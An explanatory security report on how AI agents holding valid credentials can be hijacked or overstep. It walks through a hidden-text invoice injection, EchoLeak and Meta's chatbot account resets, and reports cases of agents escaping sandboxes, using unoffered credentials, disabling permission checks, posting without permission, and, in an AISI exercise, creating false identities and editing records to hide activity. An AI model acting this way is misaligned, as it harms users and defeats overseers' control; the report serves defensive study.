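Some criminals now rent services that trick people into handing over fresh tokens. These services exploit *device-code login*, a form of OAuth for televisions and other devices where typing a password is hard. Normally, the device shows a short code, and the user enters it on a phone or computer to connect the device to an account. In the attack, the victim receives a code by email for the attacker's device, and entering it connects that device to the victim's account.

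The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes one such service. An email that appears to come from a document-sharing company asks the victim to enter a code on Microsoft's genuine verification page. When the victim enters it, the attacker's device receives an access token and a refresh token. These tokens give the attacker access to the victim's Outlook mail, Teams messages and OneDrive files without a password or further multi-factor check. Kali365 first appeared in April 2026 and offers subscribers AI-written phishing emails and a dashboard for tracking victims.

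A similar kit, EvilTokens, has been in use since at least February 2026. WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, reports that criminals used it in a March campaign against more than 340 organisations. Victims complete a real login, including the two-factor check, so the login looks legitimate to Microsoft. Microsoft can also see that a new device is requesting access, but new devices are common.

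A device code normally expires after 15 minutes, which used to make it awkward to send by email. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* reports that attackers in a campaign that Microsoft's researchers studied got around the limit by generating new codes automatically. AI and automation made an existing trick easier to run at scale, but the victim, rather than an AI product, gave the attacker access.

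The FBI's main advice is to block device-code login for everyone except those who need it. This is one of the few attack routes here that a single setting can close, because most office workers never connect a television to their work account. The FBI also recommends first checking which equipment relies on the feature, and exempting emergency accounts so that administrators don't lock themselves out.

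Other attackers have used AI agents to find credentials that people exposed by accident. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on November 5, reports that attackers set agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. These secrets work like passwords for programs, and developers sometimes leave them in published code. Anyone who has a program's secret can act as that program inside the organisations where it is installed. In the cases Microsoft observed, the attackers' agents found the secrets and then used the compromised applications inside the victims' systems.

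Suppose the maker of Ana's assistant left its application secret in public code. The bank relies partly on that secret to tell the assistant apart from an impostor, so a thief who copied it would pass the client check described earlier. The thief would still need Ana's own grant to reach her account through an ordinary OAuth connection. In a company, however, an administrator may have given an application standing access of its own, and then the secret alone can be enough to get in. Developers can protect against this by keeping secrets out of code and replacing any that leak, since deleting the file doesn't affect existing copies.

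The agents in Microsoft's report ran on ARTEX, an AI framework for *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) compares it to earlier testing tools that criminals adopted, though they adopted ARTEX much faster. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. The groups used it to speed up work they already did, such as mapping networks and attacking credentials. This suggests that AI has so far shortened the time between a credential's leak and its abuse more than it has created new kinds of theft.

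The company Chainalysis suffered such an attack in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports that an attack by AI agents exposed the names, usernames, password hashes and live tokens of all its users. The tokens were the more urgent problem because an unprotected token works at once, whereas a thief has to crack a password hash, which is a scrambled form of the password, before using it. Chainalysis shut down services in response.

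### An intrusion that nobody may have intended

WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software to developers, disclosed in early November 2026 that someone had gained access to an internal tool used by its sales and customer-facing teams (WorkOS, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026). The first bulletin discussed the incident alongside AI-assisted attacks.

Four days later, WorkOS revised its account in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). A security researcher had come forward and explained that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the researcher was using ARTEX to measure how well agents hack and had not meant the agent to touch WorkOS. The agent first got into the tool on October 25 and retrieved customer records in bulk on October 30. WorkOS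 noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database that day, traced them to the tool and cut off public access to it.

This explanation rests on what the researcher told WorkOS, but the incident helps show what a service can learn from a request. WorkOS's own tool passed the queries to the customer database, so their origin looked familiar, but their volume led to their detection. WorkOS could not tell from the volume whether a criminal, a careless researcher or a malfunctioning agent was behind them, and needed the researcher's account to find out. It also found four security gaps that had let the agent in, and closing them beforehand would have kept the agent out regardless of anyone's intent.

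Northflank and Trigger.dev disclosed breaches at about the same time as WorkOS. In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) described all three as signs of a trend in which hackers use AI to speed up attacks and steal AI access tokens. The article came out two days before WorkOS identified the researcher's agent, so the WorkOS breach is weaker evidence of a wave of criminal attacks than it first seemed.

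Thieves want AI access tokens mainly for "LLM-jacking", running a language model at someone else's expense. A stolen login session for a personal assistant could do more harm than a large bill. A thief using Ana's session could ask the assistant to search her mail or pay an invoice, and the assistant would use the tokens it already holds. Her bank would receive the request from the assistant's usual servers, with the assistant's own key, so address restrictions and key-bound tokens would not stop the payment. Ana would have to end the stolen session at the AI company.

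### Why the access lasted so long

Most of the tokens in these cases outlived their purpose. Context.ai shut down its consumer product in March, but the shutdown could not cancel tokens the intruder had already copied. The employee's token was valid because Google had issued it and the employee's grant was still in effect. The credential used to get into Klue belonged to an integration that was never used. Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped only where the thief could not also take the refresh token, and the Kali365 kit collects both.

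How much a thief could take depended on how much access people had granted. The Drift Email tokens gave access to single mailboxes, while the Salesforce tokens gave access to years of correspondence with a company's customers. People who connect an AI tool have a reason to choose broad access, because they don't know in advance which files an agent will need and "Allow All" saves them from interruptions later. They also bear little of the risk when the account belongs to their employer.

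Many organisations also didn't know what their staff had connected. Only the Vercel employee, Vercel's administrators, Google or Context.ai could have cut off the employee's grant. Context.ai knew about an intrusion in March but not about the stolen tokens, and Vercel had no contract with Context.ai that would have prompted a warning. Elastic did better without a warning because it had a record of where it used Drift. Such a record takes little effort to keep, but it has to include the tools that employees sign up for on their own.

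Revoking the access took time even after someone found the problem. The table shows the longest known period in which an intruder could have used each kind of access.

| Access | First known misuse | Access ended | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | August 8, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 12 days |
| Drift's mail tokens | August 9, 2025 | By August 28, 2025 | Up to 19 days |
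| Klue customers' tokens | June 11, 2026 | Soon after June 12, 2026 | A day or more |
| WorkOS's internal tool | October 25, 2026 | October 30, 2026 | 5 days |

Klue's response was the fastest of these, but a day is still more than 400 times as long as the attacker took to export Cloudflare's support tickets. Revoking access that late doesn't recover the data, and it may not even end the access completely. Huntress warns that switching off an integration can leave the thief's existing sessions open, and recommends closing those as well. The stolen data can also contain more credentials, as Cloudflare's tickets did, and each of these has to be revoked separately.

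Revoking everything at the first suspicion disrupts customers, who in Klue's case lost nine working integrations while the company investigated. That is a minor disruption for a company whose sales staff can manage without Klue for a week. It would be more serious for Ana if her assistant pays her suppliers, because late payments could harm her business. But she has an advantage over a large company because she can disconnect the assistant at her bank and mail provider herself, without waiting for its maker to investigate. To do that, she has to hear about the breach and remember both places where she gave the assistant access.

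## How can an agent with valid credentials act against its user's wishes?

Ana's assistant reads her mail and has access to her bank account, so a fraudster can get it to misuse her tokens by sending her an email, without having to steal them. The assistant can also overstep its instructions with no fraudster involved. In both cases, the bank receives a genuine token from the program that Ana gave it to.

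### Hardy's compiler

This problem is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory called SYSX, so that it could store statistics there on how people used it.

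The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It was meant to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using for a particular file. Ana's assistant has the same problem when it reads an invoice from a stranger.

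| At Tymshare | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
| The customer who names the billing file | The fraudster who sends the invoice |
| The file name | The account number on the invoice |
| Permission to write in SYSX | A token with the `payments.create` scope |
| The operating system | The bank |
| The billing records | Ana's €2,400 |

The fraudster has more influence over the assistant than the Tymshare customer had over the compiler. The customer could choose a file name but could not change what the compiler did with it. Text in an invoice can affect both which tools the assistant uses and the details it gives them, so the fraudster could use one invoice to request a payment and copies of Ana's mail.

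Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a resource and also carries the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because they wouldn't have one. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, recommends capabilities for AI agents. Ana's bank could, for example, issue a reference for each supplier she has approved and accept payments only through those references, so it would reject a payment to a new account number taken from an invoice.

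Capabilities solve less of the problem for an assistant than they did for a compiler. The compiler's programmers could write code that always used one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. A language model chooses among all the capabilities it holds after reading text from many people, so a stranger's email might still lead it to pay the wrong approved supplier. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and relate this to "information flow integrity", which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations. In Ana's case, that means asking whether the fraudster's text could have affected the payment, which can't be determined by checking her token.

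### One invoice, step by step

Suppose Ana types "deal with today's invoices". One of them comes from a fraudster who has registered a domain name much like a real supplier's. It looks ordinary, but it contains white text on a white background, readable by software, saying that the supplier has changed banks and needs the money today.

1. The mail provider checks the incoming email. It passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, because the fraudster controls the domain that sent it.
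2. The assistant asks the mail provider for the email. Its token is genuine and includes `mail.read`, so the provider hands the email over.
3. The software around the language model extracts the invoice's text, including the hidden part, and adds it to the model's input next to Ana's instruction.
4. The model produces a call to `pay_invoice` with the fraudster's account number and the amount of €2,400.
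5. The software attaches Ana's bank token and proves that it holds the assistant's private key.
6. The bank confirms that the token is valid, that it belongs to this assistant, and that it covers payments. The bank then pays.

All of these checks gave correct results. The request went wrong inside the assistant, between the third and fourth steps, where neither the bank nor the mail provider had any checks.

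The case is harder because Ana asked the assistant to deal with invoices, which could reasonably include paying them. Even if the bank could read her message, nothing in it would rule out this payment.

### What MCP leaves to developers

Many assistants reach mailboxes and payment systems through MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its rules require a server to check that each token it receives was meant for it, but they don't prevent several problems that can arise between that check and the agent's action.

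MCP does not require a separate permission for each tool. A developer might put `list_invoices` and `pay_invoice` on the same server and protect both with one scope. If Ana then granted the assistant a token to list her invoices, it could use the same token to pay them. The developer can prevent this by requiring a different scope for each tool.

A call need not include Ana's instruction or refer to when she agreed to payments. A call she asked for can therefore be byte-for-byte identical to one caused by hidden text in an invoice.

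A single agent can also use tools from many MCP servers, and the model reads all their results together. So text from the mail server can lead to a call to the bank's server, which cannot detect that an email was involved. The model also reads the tool descriptions, which each server's operator writes. The operator of a malicious calendar server could write a description that steers the model towards the payment tool, even if Ana never opened her calendar.

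MCP recommends, but does not require, that users be able to refuse a tool call. Refusal would prevent payment of the forged invoice only if the assistant showed Ana the account number and she compared it with the one in her records. If the assistant asks about every call, Ana will probably get into the habit of clicking "yes".

An assistant with custom-built connections to the same mailbox and bank would have most of these problems too. MCP adds to them mainly by making it easy to combine tools whose developers never planned for them to be used together. A careful developer can follow the standard and still use separate scopes and ask the user to confirm payments.

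### Two assistants that did what outsiders asked

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites it as a case in which planted instructions could extract data without any action by the user. The researchers who found it in 2025 showed that an outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email and internal documents. The instructions led Copilot to put confidential text into an image's web address, and the employee's browser sent that text to the outsider when it tried to load the image.

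Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw and reported that it had not affected any customers. Copilot read only files the employee was allowed to read, and it didn't need permission to send mail to leak their contents. Ana's assistant could leak her correspondence in the same way if it displayed images in its answers, even if she had refused it the `mail.send` scope.

Meta launched an AI support assistant in March 2026 to resolve account problems "from start to finish", including password resets, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Attackers found that they could ask it to link someone else's Instagram account to their own email address. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the assistant does this and sends a one-time code to the new address. The attacker then uses the code to reset the password. The attackers defaced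 accounts belonging to the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to April 17, 44 days before Meta discovered it on May 31. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor login and had probably been accessed by hackers, but that the real owners may have made some of these logins, so the true number may be lower.

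The assistant was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it could reset passwords for accounts that the person talking to it had no right to control. Meta, however, said the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the email address in the request with the one on the account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thought the case barely counted as prompt injection and criticised Meta for giving a support bot the power to hand over accounts. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, expected Meta to block this tactic but argued that there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class".

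Both views can be right, because they concern different parts of the system. Ordinary code that refused unknown email addresses would have stopped this attack, however persuasive the attacker was. But it would not stop someone from persuading the assistant to take a different action that has no such check. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

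Two-factor login also protected people here, and even a code sent by text message would probably have been enough, because the attackers still had to log in to Instagram after resetting the password. Two-factor login doesn't protect Ana against a forged invoice, because her assistant is already logged in.

### How often planted instructions work

Developers measure prompt injection by the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which an agent follows the planted instructions. This rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports figures Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test where the model used software through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt.

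If each attempt were an independent draw with the same chance *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

`P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

With *p* at 17.8%, this passes 78.6% by the eighth attempt and is almost 100% by the 200th. The measured rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some cases and almost never in others. An average can therefore hide a few situations in which an assistant is very likely to comply, which a patient attacker will look for.

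Later models do better. The Decoder reports results for Claude Opus 5 on two tests, one of agents using a web browser and one from the security firm Gray Swan. Browser agents are hard to protect because, as Anthropic points out, any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain instructions, and the agent can respond with many kinds of action. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, has a harder test called *FrontierBreach*. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts serious results such as stolen data or ransomware. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside material. If that score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 2.9% succeeded.

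| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
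| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | k=5, medium effort | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | k=5, medium effort | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | k=5, medium effort | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | k=5, medium effort | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | FrontierBreach | k=5, medium effort | 91.4% |
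| GPT-6 Sol | Hidden instructions | OpenAI's own test | About 2.9% |

In tests of this kind, *k* usually means the number of tries per case. The tests use different attacks, so one model's 2% on one test can't be compared with another model's 8% on a different test. Opus 5 alone scores 0%, 2.0% and 10.0%, depending on the test. The 0% comes from 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. But real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can study a model after its developer has finished testing it.

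PromptArmor has a commercial interest in reporting high success rates and built its test to find attacks that work, so its rates are probably higher than an ordinary fraudster would achieve. Its comparison between models is more useful. Newer models are often safer, but not always. Attacks succeeded against Kimi K3 in 31.4% of cases and against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro in 50.0%. The company behind Ana's assistant could replace a model that resists nearly all these attacks with one that resists only half, and her bank would still see the same token.

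A 2% rate is low for one user but attractive to a criminal who can send the same invoice to many businesses. If someone could reproduce the Gray Swan result for Opus 5 against 10,000 businesses, about 200 of their assistants would comply. Spam filters and banks' fraud checks would reduce the number of successful thefts, but the attack would also cost very little.

### Overstepping without an attacker

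Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to deceive them. In March 2026, Meta confirmed an internal incident that it had rated "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer had posted a technical question on a company forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. The engineer followed its incorrect advice and exposed a large amount of sensitive data to employees who had no right to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026).

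The agent overstepped when it posted the reply, but a person with valid access made the change that exposed the data. Tighter permissions for the agent might have kept the reply off the forum, but they would not have helped if the colleague had read the same advice in private and passed it on. Meta could have limited the damage by restricting what one engineer could change without a second person's review.

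A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval.

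Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

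AISI gave the agents a goal but did not tell them to deceive anyone. It also misconfigured some prompts, which made the task seem impossible without exceeding its limits. This explains part of the behaviour, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The one-in-five rate therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that Mythos 5 would overstep in a fresh test, let alone in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself regarded the behaviour as severe.

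These agents made their own accounts on GitHub, where the project's code was stored, whereas Ana's assistant acts through a user's account. GitHub could confirm that each request came from the account it named, but that account didn't belong to a real person. AISI discovered the activity because its security team noticed data leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

Agents have sometimes acted outside their test environments. Anthropic (2026) disclosed four incidents in which its own cyber evaluations affected outside parties.

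Anthropic has also measured how often its models take access that nobody offered them. It placed them in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer system. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

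Mythos 5 was thus more than twelve times as likely as Mythos 5.2 to use access it had not been given. A service that received one of those credentials would see a valid login whichever model used it. The improvement may be smaller in practice than in the test, because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

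Overstepping seems much rarer in ordinary work than in tests that invite it. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes started helper agents with their permission checks switched off to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million responses a day could still see up to 100 cases daily. Each would be hard to spot because an agent that oversteps to finish a job makes much the same requests as one that does the job properly.

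### How much would tighter permissions prevent?

A security engineer might call most of these incidents ordinary permission errors. The usual remedy is *least privilege*, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. Meta gave a support bot power over accounts without a working check on email addresses. AISI gave agents open internet access for a task that needed only certain downloads, and it now plans finer network controls. Anthropic deliberately weakened its sandbox. In each case, stricter limits would have prevented at least some of the unwanted actions, whatever the model tried to do.

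Narrower permissions would have only partly fixed the problem with Hardy's compiler. Tymshare could have protected the billing records by letting the compiler write only to the statistics file, rather than to the whole directory. But a customer could then have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it. The compiler needed permission to write to that file to do its job.

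Suppose Ana's bank let her set much finer limits than `payments.create`, so that the assistant could pay only her twelve regular suppliers, at account numbers she has confirmed, up to €2,500 per payment and €10,000 per month. Suppose her mail provider also let it read only those suppliers' messages and send none. Either restriction would stop the forged invoice, because the assistant couldn't open an email from the fraudster's domain and couldn't pay an unknown account.

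The assistant could still pay an invoice that Ana is disputing because the goods arrived damaged. It could pay an invoice twice after the supplier sends a reminder, or pay everything today when she wanted to wait for money from a customer. A dishonest supplier could charge €2,400 for goods worth €1,400 and add hidden text describing the price as already agreed. All of these payments stay within her limits, and some would be correct at another time.

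The limits make these mistakes much less costly. Ana can lose at most €10,000 in a month, and the money goes to businesses she knows and can ask for a refund. Under `payments.create`, a stranger could have taken her whole balance. But her bank would have to build such limits, and she would have to update them whenever a supplier changed banks or sent a larger bill. Tymshare's rules for opening files grew until they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy recalls that each new permission created security holes and each new restriction broke programs people relied on.

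Ana could go further and remove the assistant's ability to make payments, so that it only reads invoices and tells her what is due. She would still rely on its summaries when deciding what to pay, much as Meta's engineer relied on an agent's advice. If hidden text led the assistant to report a reminder as a new invoice, Ana might log in to her bank and pay the same bill a second time herself.

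## What happens to monitoring, access rules and account checks that rely on a verified origin?

When Ana disputes a payment, her bank checks its records to find out who made it. The bank also compares new payments with her past ones. Other companies ban automated programs from their websites, or check who their customers are before selling them a risky product. In each case, the company starts from a verified origin and infers something more, such as that Ana made the payment herself or that a customer can be trusted. If an agent is working through the account, that inference can be wrong even when the account passes every check.

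### Audit logs

An audit log records which account did what, and when. Investigators use it to reconstruct events and to hold someone responsible. Holding someone responsible assumes that the account's owner chose the actions listed under their name.

If Ana's assistant works through her logged-in browser, that assumption fails, because the log records its actions as hers. In an example from Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), an employee's agent reads a web page with planted instructions and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The log shows the employee running an export they were allowed to run. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking the employee's, because they share it.

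If Ana disputes a payment, the bank's log can't show whether she or the assistant made it. This can hurt Ana if the assistant did make it, or the bank if she made it herself, now regrets it and blames the assistant.

Requests are harder to trace when one agent hands work to others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated requests that nobody can trace to a task a human authorized. Agents in the middle of a chain may drop or summarise the original task when they delegate work. Investigators also need every log in the chain to be available, consistent and searchable, so one company that deletes its logs after 30 days can make the whole chain untraceable.

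Surveys suggest that many organisations have this problem, but the figures should be read with caution. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. According to the paper, the rest run agents on credentials inherited from people or on shared API keys (45.6%), which are fixed secrets that programs send with their requests. Shadow AI Watch traces both figures to a 2026 survey by Gravitee, and Claw Times puts the survey's sample at 919 executives and practitioners.

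Shadow AI Watch describes the 45.6% more narrowly, as the share of teams that use shared keys to authenticate agents to each other. The two figures therefore appear to measure different things, and a team could be in both groups. They don't show that 45.6% of organisations run all their agents on shared keys.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, ran two surveys on related topics. The identity company Aembit commissioned one, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives a fuller breakdown of the responses to that survey. CSA ran the other with Strata, which also sells identity software.

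| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Treat agents as independent identities | 21.9% |
| Gravitee | Use shared API keys between agents | 45.6% |
| CSA and Aembit | Agents use an application's or running program's identity | 52% |
| CSA and Aembit | Agents use a shared or generic service account | 43% |
| CSA and Aembit | Agents have their own dedicated identity | 36% |
| CSA and Aembit | Agents use a human user's identity | 31% |
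| CSA and Aembit | Cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity | 68% |
| CSA and Strata | Use or plan to use static API keys | 44% |
| CSA and Strata | Keep a real-time registry of agents | 21% |
| CSA and Strata | Can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments | 28% |

The identity answers in the Aembit survey add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods. The 31% that let agents use a person's identity are closest to Ana's case. With a shared service account, the log may not even show which agent acted.

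All three companies behind these surveys sell products for the problem they measured. Gravitee (2026), for example, described its own agent-management platform when it announced its results. The figures also count organisations rather than actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* infers from the 28% that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an organisation that can trace its agents in nine systems out of ten would still answer no.

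Logs remain good evidence of what happened, as they were for Cloudflare and Huntress after the token thefts. Ana's bank can show that €2,400 went to a new account number at 9:14. To find out why, an investigator would need the assistant's own log, which might show that it opened a forged invoice seconds earlier. But the assistant's maker writes and stores that log, and may be liable for what it shows. If the assistant had a separate identity, the bank's record would at least show that the assistant sent the payment.

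### Anomaly detection

A bank can notice that a payment is unusual without knowing who made it. *Anomaly detection* compares new activity with an account's past pattern, such as the usual hours, devices, payees and amounts. The bank infers that a request that fits the pattern probably came from the same person for the same sort of reason, and looks more closely at one that doesn't.

Once Ana connects her assistant, her payments come from a cloud server, perhaps at 3 a.m. and several within a few seconds. If the bank keeps comparing them with her old pattern, it raises an alert about nearly everything the assistant does. If it learns the new pattern, rapid night-time payments from a cloud server become normal for her account, and a thief who makes such payments is less likely to be noticed.

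The new pattern may not last either. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents have no stable "behavioral anchor", because the same input can produce different outputs and changing an agent's configuration can change what it does. If the assistant's maker switches to another model, the activity on Ana's account may change even though her wishes haven't. A forged invoice for an ordinary amount, however, may fit her pattern well.

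The bank could keep separate patterns for Ana and her assistant if it could tell them apart. Researchers recently measured how well websites can make that distinction.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven browsing agents and 546 sessions from 56 students, then trained a classifier to recognise who was visiting. They scored it by F1, which combines how many sessions of each kind it finds with how often its labels are right, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using only browser properties, such as screen size and fonts, and 0.9994 using typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

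The agents behaved very differently from people. Three agents pasted text instead of typing it. Another, Browser Use, typed with an average gap of about 5 milliseconds between keys, and agents scrolled in jumps rather than smoothly. People were much slower and less regular. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents, so websites were not yet getting much protection from these differences.

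The classifier was trained on the same seven agents it later recognised, so its score doesn't show how it would handle an agent it hadn't seen. Developers can also change how an agent types. When the forum task's instructions asked for keystrokes, Claude switched from filling in text fields directly to pressing keys, but it typed with almost no delay and remained easy to spot.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that could label a session only as human or bot. Three of them labeled between 30.0% and 39.1% of agent sessions as human. With "agent" as a third label, the detectors caught every agent session, even when the agent replayed mouse movements recorded from real people.

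That result depends on Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser from a program. Playwright doesn't produce the raw stream of pointer and wheel signals that a physical mouse does, so the detectors learned to recognise the tool rather than a language model's reasoning. The comparison may also have been too easy, because the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read web pages.

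Neither method would help Ana's bank if the assistant pays through the bank's payment interface, because there is no mouse or keyboard activity to observe. Even a perfect agent detector couldn't distinguish a payment on a genuine invoice from one on a forged invoice, since the assistant makes both. The bank could use the detector to enforce a ban on payments by agents, but not to decide which of an agent's payments Ana wanted.

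#### The base-rate problem

Suppose the bank instead builds a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The bank runs it on 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful.

- The detector catches 95% of the 10 harmful actions, which is 9 or 10 of them.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless actions, which is about 10,000.

So the bank gets about 10,000 alerts, and only about one in 1,050 is real. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, the job would take more than 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The chance that an alert is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

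`P(harmful | alert) = d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))`

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *h* is the share of actions that are harmful. Because *h* is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct alerts, and raising *d* barely changes the result.

| Detector | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
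| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Two independent 95%/1% detectors that must agree | 9.0 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Agents raise it instead, because they work at odd hours and in sudden bursts. If it reached 3%, the bank would have 30,000 false alarms for the same handful of real cases.

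Combining detectors helps a great deal if they make different mistakes, but in practice their mistakes overlap. For example, a legitimate first payment to a new supplier may trigger two false alarms, one for the unknown payee and another for the unusual amount.

An alert also takes less work to check if the bank sends it to the customer instead of an analyst. If the million actions came from 100,000 customers, 10,000 alerts would average one question for every ten customers. Ana could say within a minute whether she recognises a payee, and the bank could hold the payment until she answered. Asking the customer is too slow to stop data theft unless the service also holds the export, since the attacker in the Drift case copied Cloudflare's support tickets in under four minutes.

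Detection works best on activity that almost no honest user produces, such as a sudden export of every customer record. Some AI-driven attacks stand out in this way. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds current attack frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency warns that future ones may put more effort into stealth.

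### Websites' rules against automated access

Many websites forbid automated programs in their terms of service. When a customer logs in, the site treats the visitor as a person who has accepted those terms. This assumption is wrong when a shopping agent works through the customer's own browser, because the visitor is then a program, which the site may have forbidden even though the customer allowed it.

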